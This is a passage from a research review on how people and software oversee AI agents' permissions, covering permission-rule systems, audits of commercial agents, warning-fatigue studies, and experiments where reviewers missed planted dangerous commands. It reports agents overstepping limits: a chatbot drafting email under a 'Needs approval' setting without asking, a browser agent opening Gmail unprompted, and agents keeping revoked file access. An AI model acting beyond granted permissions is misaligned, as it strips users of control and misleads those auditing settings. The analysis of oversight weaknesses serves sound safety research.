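The user can also set bans that no approval overrides, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". Because Conleash uses information-flow labels, this ban would still stop an agent that had compressed a private file before emailing it. Conleash always labels the output as sensitive after a call that executes a program.

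A reviewer sees the folder and the recipient but not the classification behind them. For each call, a language model proposes the four properties, and ordinary code applies the rules. If the model classifies a deletion as a read, the code will apply the rule for reads. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only for the simplified description of a call.

Li and colleagues tested Conleash on 984 sequences of tool calls, which a model generated and they then checked. Most sequences contained a call that went beyond earlier approvals or broke a ban. Conleash let through 98.3% of the acceptable calls and flagged or blocked 99.4% of the others. The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, with 1,435 tool calls in total. Conleash detected 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary, while an "always" rule for each tool detected none.

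The second comparison favours Conleash, because Li and colleagues used its own definition of a boundary to label the calls. Crossing a boundary also isn't necessarily overreach, because a developer who has allowed edits in one project may be happy with an edit in another. Conleash can only prompt the developer for approval.

In a study with 16 participants, people chose "always" in 46.3% of their decisions when it had a limited scope, compared with 13.3% when it covered the whole tool. Earlier approvals then settled 41.9% of the tool calls without a prompt. People seem more willing to make a lasting decision when it is narrow. Li and colleagues argue that the limited scope also improves security, since the user gets a new prompt when the agent goes beyond it. That depends on the user reading the prompt, and only three of the 16 had said beforehand that they read prompts carefully.

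### Policies in ordinary language

Anyone can write a restriction such as "only send emails to people at my company", but a person or a program has to translate it into a formal rule. Conleash uses one model call to write the rule and a separate call to write test cases, and it rejects any rule that fails a test. Study participants wrote 48 bans and restrictions, and Conleash correctly translated and enforced 45 of them. The other three, including "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it.

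Other sentences are clear to a person but have no equivalent in the formal language. Conleash cannot express "never add external attendees to calendar events", because its language has no way to tell an internal email address from an external one. It also cannot express "allow for today". Users cannot detect either problem by rereading their own sentence, so an interface needs to show which parts of it became a rule.

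*AC4A* has this kind of review step, but a list of correct permissions can still mislead users. If two permissions cover a user's October appointments, removing one leaves the agent with access through the other, and the user is responsible for spotting the overlap. When AC4A denies an access, the dashboard shows the missing permission so that the user can add it and the agent can try again. This is convenient when the task needs the access, but it also makes granting more access the easy next step.

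Some systems predict the policy. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied which factors influence people's permission decisions and built an assistant that predicts a user's future decisions. This requires little work from the user, but a prediction is harder to audit than a written rule, because checking the assistant's past decisions may not show a reviewer what it will allow in the future. According to Michael and Roesner, two other proposals update a policy based on the user's decisions and give the user no way to prevent or reverse the update.

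### From tool names to consequences

Yan's approach keeps the user's choices simple. The user sets one rule each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data, and software must then work out which of these each tool can do. The software labels the action and the data separately, because a harmless action such as reading can involve sensitive data such as a bank record. It also labels whether a tool affects other people, money or the physical world.

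The translator is a language model that reads a tool's name, its description and the format of its inputs. It assigns labels once, when the agent discovers the tool, and stores them. A program between the agent and the tool then applies the user's rules to each call. If several rules match, the strictest one applies. If the model reports low confidence, the user gets a prompt.

To test it, Yan selected 120 tools from a collection of 538, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled every tool from the same information the model would get. The model's labels for what a tool does agreed with theirs more often than those of three simpler methods:

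| Method | Agreement on the main action | Agreement on the full label set |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 90.0% | 72.5% |
| Matching keywords | 78.3% | 43.3% |
| OAuth-style scopes (read, write, admin) | 75.8% | 16.7% |
| Copying the most similar tool | 45.8% | 43.3% |

Yan had used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions. On the other 100, agreement on the full set was slightly lower, at 69.0%.

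The gap between the two columns matters for permissions. For example, a tool might create a calendar event and email an invitation to every guest. A translator that labels it "create" gets the main action right, but the tool would still send invitations even if the user has banned sending.

Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and stopped 4% of those they should have allowed. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interventions to 7%. d′, which measures how well the two kinds of tool were separated, was about 2.8 without this fallback and 2.7 with it, so the fallback reduced misses by intervening more often, not by separating the tools better. Most of the model's mistakes were above the confidence threshold, and only three of the 120 tools fell below it.

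Yan also ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools and ten clear ones. The clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of the difficult tools got different action labels on different runs. The program stores the first answer, so a user wouldn't see this variation and would keep whichever labels came first, even if they were wrong.

These figures describe honest tools. Yan did not test misleading descriptions, and the human labels also rely on what the descriptions claim. The model can't distinguish a harmless call from a risky one when a single tool can make both, since it never looks at the arguments of a call. Yan concludes that the translator is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. (In Yan's study of human supervision, researcher-checked labels replaced the model's, so these errors did not affect its results.)

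### Comparing designs with simulated users

For *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a platform on which researchers can try different permission designs with the same agent. They tested six designs in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user answering the prompts. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and AI help could reduce the mental effort of deciding, but no design was best in every situation.

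They illustrate the difficulty with an email that asks for the details of a family reunion. The sender could be a relative or a stranger, and often only the user can tell. A design that never asks the user will therefore get some of these cases wrong, however good its model is. But people get tired of answering when a design asks about everything.

One of the Janus designs turns a single decision into a broader rule, much as Conleash does. Yan reports that in the simulations, a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one. Because programs answered the prompts, the experiment can show how fatigue would affect each design, but measuring how quickly real people tire and what they overlook when tired requires human participants.

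### What five commercial agents did

Between late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and two modes of ChatGPT. They connected the chatbots to a Gmail account created for the test and gave the desktop agents access to a folder. They then assigned tasks under each available setting, withdrew the access, and checked whether the agent had lost it.

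The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed the call marked as requiring no approval, and when Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

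Michael and Roesner attribute the behaviour to an automatic reviewer that doesn't notify the user and that nobody can turn off without revoking access to the tool. They may be right, but they couldn't see inside the product, and the log would look the same if Anthropic had exempted drafts from approval. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is also weak evidence. A draft is about the least harmful thing an email tool can produce, but a reviewer who checked the settings page would have wrongly concluded that Claude always asks first.

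Michael and Roesner found no way in the Claude Cowork app to revoke its permission to read or delete files in a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the history and still had it when reopened, contrary to a warning in the app. As far as the researchers could determine, only the operating system's controls or uninstalling the app would end the access permanently. Someone auditing the current session would therefore miss an older one that could still delete files.

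ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser. Michael and Roesner could not approve or deny its actions, and without asking, it did things that required permission in chat mode, such as opening Gmail. Codex was more transparent because it had a visible setting for its automatic reviewer. The reviewer was off by default, and users could turn it on only for every tool in the session at once.

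According to Michael and Roesner, Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang found similar problems in a larger review of 18 web agents, presented in April 2026. Permissions were too coarse, and options for revoking access were deceptive or missing. Zhang and Wang also found a mismatch between what users authorise on the screen and the broader access that takes effect in the system. Reviewers can't see this mismatch in a prompt or on a settings page. To find it, they need to run a test like Michael and Roesner's, withdrawing a permission and then asking the agent to use it.

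Such findings date quickly because companies change their products. Claude Code, which was not among the five, has an auto mode that uses the automatic reviewer. According to Anthropic's current documentation, this mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan. The user's "ask" rules still produce prompts, and "never" rules still block actions. Claude Code announces the new default once, in the first session it affects, and a status bar shows the current mode.

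Some of the program's prompts also change who reviews the next action. In manual mode, a prompt about a shell command can include an option that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. A developer who accepts a plan also chooses how much to review from then on, and can choose to continue in auto mode. Shift+Tab normally switches between modes, but when a plan is waiting for approval, it approves the plan. A developer who wants to leave plan mode without accepting the plan has to press Escape first.

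## Experiments on warnings and app permissions before AI agents

Comparing designs reveals little about how people respond to permission requests, but researchers studied this long before AI agents, mostly with phone apps and browser warnings. Their participants weren't supervising an agent, so some of the results apply to agent permissions better than others.

### What phone users noticed and understood

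Until 2015, Android listed an app's permissions once, on the last page before installation, and users could accept the whole list or cancel. Like a grant to an agent, the list described what the app could do but not what it would do. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues investigated whether people read the list. They surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed another 25 in a coffee shop. The interviewers asked each person to find and install a coupon app, without mentioning their interest in security.

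Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could judge, four (17%) looked at the list of permissions. Ten knew about the list but ignored it, including three who said they had stopped looking. The other ten had never noticed it. The sample is small, but a similar share of online survey respondents (17.5%) said they had looked at permissions the last time they downloaded an app.

People could read the list and still misunderstand it. In the survey, each person saw three of 11 permission warnings and selected what each one allowed. Only eight of 302 people got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers contained at least one correct option. Many errors seem to have come from the large category headings above the permissions. Android put the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost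 you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card, while 35% knew that it let the app place calls.

The interviewers also asked participants whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Among the 21 whose app lacked this permission, 11 thought it could send messages anyway, and several of them pointed to another permission, such as internet access. One had some Android programming experience but didn't know whether texting had its own permission. To rule out an action, users have to know which permissions are missing from the list, and Android had 134 permissions at the time.

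An agent's list of tools is even harder to read this way. A developer who sees no email tool on the list can't rule out the agent sending email, because it may be able to do so from a script if it can run Python.

Felt and colleagues found that a fifth of the people they interviewed knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well. They suggested that this minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews of suspicious apps. This could work for an app that thousands of people install, but usually only the developer using an AI agent sees its request to run a command in a project.

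### Browser warnings in the laboratory and in ordinary use

When a browser can't verify a website's identity, it shows an SSL warning, named after the protocol that secures the connection. The cause may be an attacker intercepting the connection or just a badly configured website. Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues tested these warnings in *Crying Wolf* (2009) on 100 people who were looking up information in a laboratory. According to Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013), between 55% and 90% of these participants, depending on the browser, clicked through the warning to reach their bank's website, and between 60% and 100% did so to reach a university library's website.

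Akhawe and Felt then measured what people did in ordinary use. They collected data on 25.4 million warnings from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share it. The share of warnings that people clicked through was much lower than the laboratory studies suggested, except for Chrome's SSL warning:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Website may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Website may be a phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
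| Website's identity not verified (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

(The Firefox SSL figure comes from people using a test version of the browser.)

Part of the difference probably comes from better warnings, since browsers had changed in the meantime, but the laboratory setting also matters. In a later study modelled on that of Sunshine and colleagues, 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. People supervising a simulated agent with someone else's money may be similarly careless, so such experiments could underestimate how well people would protect their own files.

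The low clickthrough rates for malware warnings are a poor guide to permission prompts. Nearly all malware warnings are correct, so the right response is almost always to leave, as the browser recommends. A coding agent may show the same kind of prompt for a harmless command and a disastrous one, and the right answer is usually "yes". Chrome's SSL warning is a closer comparison because it often appeared when nothing was wrong. Earlier research had found false SSL warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular secure websites. Many of the people who clicked through may therefore have been right, and the 70.2% clickthrough rate doesn't measure how many dangers they missed.

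The timing suggests that many Chrome users who clicked through an SSL warning did not read much of it. Of these users, 47% clicked through within 1.5 seconds, while it took 3.5 seconds for 47% of those who left to decide. People also clicked through the most common type of SSL error fastest and most often. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, but it could also mean that people had correctly learned that this error was usually harmless. A reviewer who quickly approves the same test command for the fiftieth time may likewise have learned that the command is usually harmless.

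Extra confirmation steps seem to do little to stop people from bypassing warnings. Chrome required two clicks to bypass a malware warning and Firefox only one, yet Chrome users bypassed it more often. In Firefox's three-click SSL warning, about 85% of people who reached the last step completed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see the warning and then click whatever is needed to carry it out. People opened the "Help me understand" link in only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings, so if a push would go to a public repository, the prompt should show this directly, not behind a link.

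Two equally careful people can also have different click-through rates if only one person's software saves past decisions. Firefox stored a user's exceptions by default, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one suspicious website and visits another nine times. This person clicks through one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%). Standing rules similarly lower the approval rate for an agent's requests, because they remove easy approvals from the count.

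When Google later tried Firefox's SSL warning design in Chrome, the click-through rate fell from 68% to 56%, so the design explained only part of the gap between the two browsers. Google then built a new warning that made the safe choice stand out visually. After its release, the share of people who turned back rose from 37% to 62%, although Google largely failed in its other aim of making the warning easier to understand. Steering people this way works when the designer knows which answer is usually right. If an agent's permission prompt steered every user towards "deny", the catch rate and the false-alarm rate would probably both rise.

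### What repetition does to attention

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. In 2015, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance, Brock Kirwan and others used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, to study people as they viewed repeated security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further repetitions.

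The same three researchers and others followed people for longer in a study published in 2018. Over a five-day working week, brain scans and eye tracking showed that attention to warnings declined but partly recovered between days. They also ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones, and heeded them less and less. The field experiment matters because a weaker brain response doesn't prove that someone will miss a danger, since the person may just recognise a familiar screen more quickly.

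Other field evidence makes habituation look less important. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018), by Reeder, Felt and colleagues, surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about warnings they had just seen. They gave many reasons for their decisions, depending on the situation, and no single problem such as habituation dominated. But people can give reasons for a decision they made mostly out of habit, and most people see browser warnings only occasionally. Someone supervising a coding agent may answer dozens of prompts in an afternoon, which is closer to the repetition in the fMRI studies. Reviewers also catch fewer problems over long sessions with agents.

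### Why people miss rare dangers

Repetition is one problem for reviewers. Another is that nearly all of their prompts are harmless. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling airport X-ray images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rarer is called the low-prevalence effect.

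Later experiments by Wolfe and others point to two reasons people miss more targets when targets are rare. They stop searching sooner, and they need stronger evidence before they report a target. Requiring stronger evidence lowers both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, so people can miss more targets without becoming worse at telling them from harmless objects.

The tendency to stop searching early should matter most when a reviewer reads a long script or a change that spans many files. It should matter less for a one-line command, which people can read in full but still misjudge, for example because they don't know that a repository is public. The need for stronger evidence of harm should carry over to both cases, because a reviewer who has approved 500 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

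Some evidence suggests that the effect extends to text. In a 2018 experiment by Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock, people handled 300 emails as part of simulated office work, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails. Dangerous prompts from an agent may be much rarer than that, but neither this experiment nor Wolfe's tested a rate below 1%.

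Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their previous answer. Some of the misses were apparently slips by people who had got used to pressing the same button. In later studies with harder pictures, people still missed many targets even when they could correct their answers. An agent could give reviewers a similar chance to correct themselves by waiting a few seconds after each approval before it runs the command. The delay would help only reviewers who notice their mistake within those few seconds.

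### The arithmetic of rapid review

The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any real team. Suppose 20 agents each raise 30 prompts an hour and a reviewer needs 20 seconds to read a prompt. Reading them all takes

20 × 30 × 20 seconds = 12,000 seconds ≈ 3.3 hours

of work for every hour that the agents run. The team therefore needs at least four reviewers, and more if they take breaks. A single reviewer could keep up with six agents while doing nothing else. To keep up with all 20, this person would have to answer a prompt every six seconds. At 1.5 seconds each, the speed of many Chrome users, the 600 prompts would take only 15 minutes, but it's hard to see how anyone could check a shell command that quickly.

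Hiring enough reviewers doesn't solve the next problem. Suppose they catch 60% of dangerous prompts and wrongly deny 6% of safe ones, which is about how well Yan's participants did when they approved or denied every action. The share of their denials that are correct depends heavily on how common the dangerous prompts are. If p is the share of prompts that are dangerous, then

correct share of denials = (p × catch rate) ÷ [p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate]

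For 1,000 prompts, this gives:

| Dangerous prompts | Dangerous prompts denied | Safe prompts denied | Correct share of denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 54 | 53% |
| 10 | 6 | 59.4 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 59.9 | 1% |

If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, about 99 of every 100 denials would be of safe prompts. At 600 prompts an hour, the reviewers would deny about 36 safe prompts an hour and still allow a dangerous one about every four hours.

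A team might reasonably accept this if a wrong denial wastes a minute and a wrong approval deletes a customer database. But people who discover that their denials are nearly always unnecessary will probably deny less often. If they lowered their false-alarm rate to 1% without getting better at telling dangerous prompts from safe ones (the same d′), their catch rate would fall to about 30%, and still only about 3% of their denials would be correct. A filter that removes routine prompts before anyone sees them would reduce the workload and make dangerous prompts a larger share of those that remain, provided it doesn't remove dangerous prompts too.

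### Displays of what the rules add up to

In some older experiments, a better display helped people considerably. In Windows XP, a user could belong to several groups with different rights to the same file, and a ban in one group overrode a permission in another. The standard window showed the rules separately, so people had to work out the combined result themselves or find it on another screen.

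Roy Maxion and Robert Reeder built an alternative called Salmon, which displayed the effective permissions (what each person could actually do once all the rules were combined) beside the rules. In their 2005 laboratory study, people using Salmon completed tasks successfully at up to four times the rate of those using the Windows interface. Salmon also reduced one type of error by up to 94%.

In 2008, Reeder and others published Expandable Grids, an interface that shows people on one side of a table, files on the other, and effective permissions in coloured cells. Users can expand a group or folder, and click on a cell to change a permission. In a study with 36 participants, the grid did far better than the Windows interface on a wide range of tasks.

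A grid like this could solve the problem of overlapping permissions in AC4A. If the user removed only one of two permissions for the October appointments, the cell would stay marked "allowed", and the user could see at once that the agent still had access. The grid would work for folders, calendars and recipients, but not for an open-ended grant such as "run Python".

Participants in both studies were also focused on permissions because the researchers had asked them to be. These short studies don't establish whether people would open such a display without being asked, or whether they would still examine it carefully after a month.

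### Requests made in context

Felt and colleagues criticised Android's installation page partly because it appeared before users knew what the app needed the permissions for. In 2015, Android began letting apps request sensitive permissions when they first needed them. A request to use the camera makes more sense just after the user tries to take a photograph.

A weakness of asking only at first use is that the app may later use the same permission for something else. In 2015, Primal Wijesekera and others recorded how apps used permissions on the phones of 36 people and then asked them about it. The participants wanted to block over a third of the requests. In a second study with 131 people, published in 2017, the researchers built a model that used the situation and each person's earlier decisions to predict what that person would decide. It predicted 96.8% of the decisions correctly and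 made about a quarter as many errors as the system that asked only at first use. These results measure how well the model matched people's preferences, not whether those preferences were safe.

In 2012, Roesner and others proposed that phones treat actions the user takes anyway as permission. An app gets access to the camera when the user presses a camera button that the operating system controls, so the phone doesn't need to ask separately. Similarly, an agent could get access to a file when the user drags it into the conversation. But people use agents largely for steps they don't want to start themselves, and those steps involve no user action that could also grant permission.

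### Prompts that are harder to ignore

Anderson, Vance, Kirwan and their colleagues tested warnings whose appearance changes, for example in colour or images. The brain's response weakened much less with repetition for these warnings than for warnings with a fixed design. In the three-week field experiment, people who saw the changing warnings also became less careful over time, but much more slowly than people who saw the fixed design. Most people in the changing-warnings group still heeded them at the end.

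In 2013, Cristian Bravo-Lillo and others tested designs that, unlike a changing border, direct attention to the part of a prompt that matters. In one experiment, people answered the same dialog box many times, and one field in it never contained anything useful. Then critical information appeared in that field. People whose dialog box had briefly kept them from continuing and drawn their attention to the field were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people with an ordinary one.

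A follow-up experiment in 2014 varied the amount of repetition. With an ordinary dialog box, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Some of the attention-drawing designs also became less effective, but the two that forced people to interact with the field itself did not. This is the best evidence among these studies that a design can stay effective despite repetition.

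For a coding agent, an equivalent might require the developer to type the repository's name before a push. If this step added five seconds to each of the 600 prompts in the earlier example, the reviewers would spend another 50 minutes for every hour the agents run. The designer also has to know which field matters, because a developer could type the name correctly every time and still not know that the repository is public.

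### Reasoning before approval

Cognitive forcing is meant to make people think about a decision before accepting a machine's advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions with 199 participants, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to make their own choice before seeing the system's advice. Others had to wait for the advice or request it.

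The participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the system gave advice with an explanation, but they still followed it too often. They also disliked the designs that helped most. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. The experiment does not show whether the benefit would last over weeks of use.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this idea to agents. They believe that supervising agents gradually weakens the skills and attention that supervision requires. Among other things, they propose asking reviewers questions at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption an approval rests on or what evidence would change their mind. They also propose having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This is meant to keep the recommendation from influencing them, and it also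 gives auditors a record to examine.

Kopalnia Wiedzy, a Polish science news site, describes the proposal as a requirement to state reasons before approving and calls it very inconvenient. The inconvenience depends almost entirely on how often reviewers have to give a reason. If each answer takes 30 seconds, answering at all 600 prompts in an hour would take five hours, while answering at 1% of them would take three minutes. But software would have to choose the 1%, and if it misclassified a dangerous command as routine, the reviewer would not be asked for a reason. People may also learn to type "needed for the task" as automatically as they now click "yes".

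Mitchell and colleagues base their position paper on earlier research and leave it to others to test the designs they propose. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, as Buçinca's participants did, and they don't expect any single measure to be enough. They also suggest breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and regular practice at doing the work without AI.

They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether reviewers catch them. A company could use the results to estimate the catch rate, which it cannot do from approval rates. Planting errors might also counteract the low-prevalence effect. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and others found that short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay alert to rare ones afterwards. A planted prompt has to look real but do no harm if the reviewer approves it,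 and reviewing it takes time away from real prompts. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers in such ways is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the results to judge their performance.

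## Experiments on approving or denying an agent's actions

In two experiments from August 2026, people reviewed an agent's requests, which included planted bad actions. In one, they caught about one in seven dangerous commands, and in the other they blocked about six in ten of the actions that went beyond the task.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was under test. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

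The testers caught the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%), with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, and it fits the older experiments on habituation. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so they may make up more of the group that saw the command late. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement how the researchers chose when the planted command would appear.

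The automatic reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that the automatic reviewer allowed. The rest of the comparison follows from these counts:

| | Automatic reviewer blocked it | Automatic reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command ran only when both the tester and the automatic reviewer let it through, they would stop 943 commands (89.6%). The automatic reviewer alone would stop 89.0%, so adding the tester would raise the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

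A second reviewer is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic reviewer missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had done as well on these as on dangerous commands in general. The commands that the software missed were apparently also harder for people to catch, perhaps because their danger was less obvious.

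These testers had to answer the routine prompts too, so the table can't show what people would catch if the automatic reviewer screened the actions first and sent them only a few doubtful cases a day.

### How much weight the 13.6% can bear

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures in the announcement that made its automatic reviewer the default on most plans, and an agent that interrupts people less can work for longer. The announcement does not include the dangerous commands or the testers' instructions, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was. Anthropic's record of the answers is useful, but it doesn't replace an independent replication.

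Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, accepts that the automatic reviewer is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it missed 11% of the commands. He mainly doubts Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection and wants more independent confirmation of them. The chart he reproduces describes the participants as "paid developers", while the announcement's text calls them professional testers. The difference could matter because some professional software testers rarely read shell commands.

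The testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. But they may also have seen little harm in a command that wipes a test environment, just as some people felt safe clicking through browser warnings in a laboratory. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so 13.6% may well be too low for developers working on their own projects.

A bigger problem is the missing false-alarm rate. Without knowing how often the testers denied harmless commands, nobody can calculate d′, the measure of how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones. The same catch rate fits very different reviewers:

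| If testers denied this share of harmless commands | d′ would be about |
|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0 |
| 3% | 0.8 |
| 0.2% | 1.8 |

In the first row, the testers can't tell dangerous commands from safe ones at all. In the last row, they can do this fairly well but almost always approve. The right remedy depends on which row is closer to the truth. Reviewers who can't recognise a dangerous command need clearer prompts or more knowledge, but those who knowingly approve one need a reason to deny it.

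### Supervising an assistant for a simulated day

Yan's experiment with 113 people outside the software industry measures both rates. Yan recruited US residents online on 4 and 5 August 2026 and paid them $10 for a session that took about 11 minutes. Participants supervised an assistant that sorted their inbox, arranged their travel to the airport and finished their trip plans. The task required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, and the other seven were overreach.

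The prompts were in plain language, such as "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip", and showed the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants saw the technical name of the tool only if they opened a pop-up. They were told to decide while the assistant acted, as if supervising a new assistant.

Yan compared three designs for reviewing an agent's 18 actions. In the first, 34 people approved or denied every action. In the second, a model had screened the actions in advance, so eight required actions ran automatically and 44 people reviewed only the other ten, including all seven overreach actions. In the third, 35 people wrote a standing rule for each of Yan's four categories (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private data). Five actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

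| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Pre-screening by a model | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

(The time for user-written rules includes writing them.)

People with their own rules blocked 97 of 245 overreach actions. After adjusting for which actions people saw and in what order, Yan estimates that this design blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than a prompt for every action, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1. The estimated gap to pre-screening was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

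The d′ of about 1.8 calculated earlier for a prompt for every action uses pooled rates, which tend to understate d′ when some people are much more cautious than others. The same calculation gives about 2.0 for pre-screening, because the model and the people together stopped only 3.1% of required actions, compared with 5.9% with a prompt for every action. The two designs therefore seem to separate overreach from required actions about equally well.

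Pre-screening changed the mix of prompts more than it changed how much overreach people caught. With the filter, seven of the ten prompts were overreach, compared with seven of 18 without it, and the instructions said that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. Participants still approved 46% of the overreach. Research on rare targets suggests that people catch a larger share of bad cases when those cases are more common, but overreach wasn't rare in either design.

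The size of the possible harm also seems to have made little difference. Among the 34 people who decided on every action, four actions got 12 approvals each: the $12 insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading bank transactions, and reading private messages. Only a public post about the trip got clearly fewer, with seven. Some people may have approved an action because they thought it was harmless or useful, which is reasonable for an old timesheet, but they still allowed something the task didn't include.

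### Standing rules that postponed the decision

Participants could set a rule to decide a whole category in advance, but they usually chose to be asked. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

The "ask" rules sent most of the overreach actions (199) to a prompt, and participants approved 133 of them (66.8%). Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31. In this design, participants personally approved about 90% of the overreach actions that went through.

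They approved overreach more often than people in the other designs, who approved 40.3% of such prompts when they decided on every action and 46.1% after pre-screening. This may be partly because people who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts for it, which left the more permissive participants to answer. But this can't explain the whole difference. Two participants' rules allowed the assistant to read private messages, and ten participants' rules banned it. Even with these twelve people included, the assistant read the messages of 19 of 35 participants (54%), compared with 12 of 34 (35%) when people decided on every action.

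People who have written a rule may feel that they have already dealt with the risk, and so examine the prompt less carefully. This is a guess, because Yan did not collect participants' reasons. Participants with an "ask" rule did sometimes change their answers. They approved the action in 24 of the 56 cases where the prompt was for something they had said, before the task, that the assistant should never do.

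A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions without stopping anything the task required. Only ten of the 35 people chose it. They didn't know what the assistant would try to do, so it was sensible to keep the option open, but they then had to notice the overreach later.

Participants reported feeling a high degree of control in all three designs. None of Yan's five ratings, which also covered effort and understanding, differed reliably between the designs. A company relying on satisfaction surveys would therefore have missed that one design let through much more overreach than another.

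Yan suggests that before users save an "ask" rule, the software should show them which actions would need their approval. After a user approves several similar actions, the software could also propose a narrower rule, such as one that allows messages to a particular person but still requires approval for new recipients. The experiment tested neither idea.

The study is also limited because its day was simulated and nobody could lose money or data. Yan first assigned people to the designs at random, then recruited more people only for the user-written rules to even out the groups. The result doesn't seem to depend on these additions. Among the 94 people from the initial random assignment, user-written rules blocked 25 points less overreach than a prompt for every action, though only 16 of the 94 had written rules. Yan, the study's only author, preregistered its design, which limits the freedom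 to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The two main predictions failed. Writing rules did not reliably save time, and the results matched people's earlier preferences no better than pre-screening did.

### Watching an agent use manipulative websites

Some agents operate a web browser much as a person does, by looking at pages and clicking. Their reviewers watch the screen as the agent works and decide when to step in. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do this on websites with dark patterns, designs that manipulate visitors. They built 16 websites modelled on popular shopping, social media and video services, and put one dark pattern on each. For example, one website added an extra item to the shopping cart, and another pre-ticked a box consenting to data sharing.

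Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent on the other eight. The agent was OpenAI's Operator, which had performed best in the researchers' earlier tests. Participants watched a recording of the agent, with its written plan beside the browser, and could pause the video at any time. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. The researchers did not mention dark patterns beforehand.

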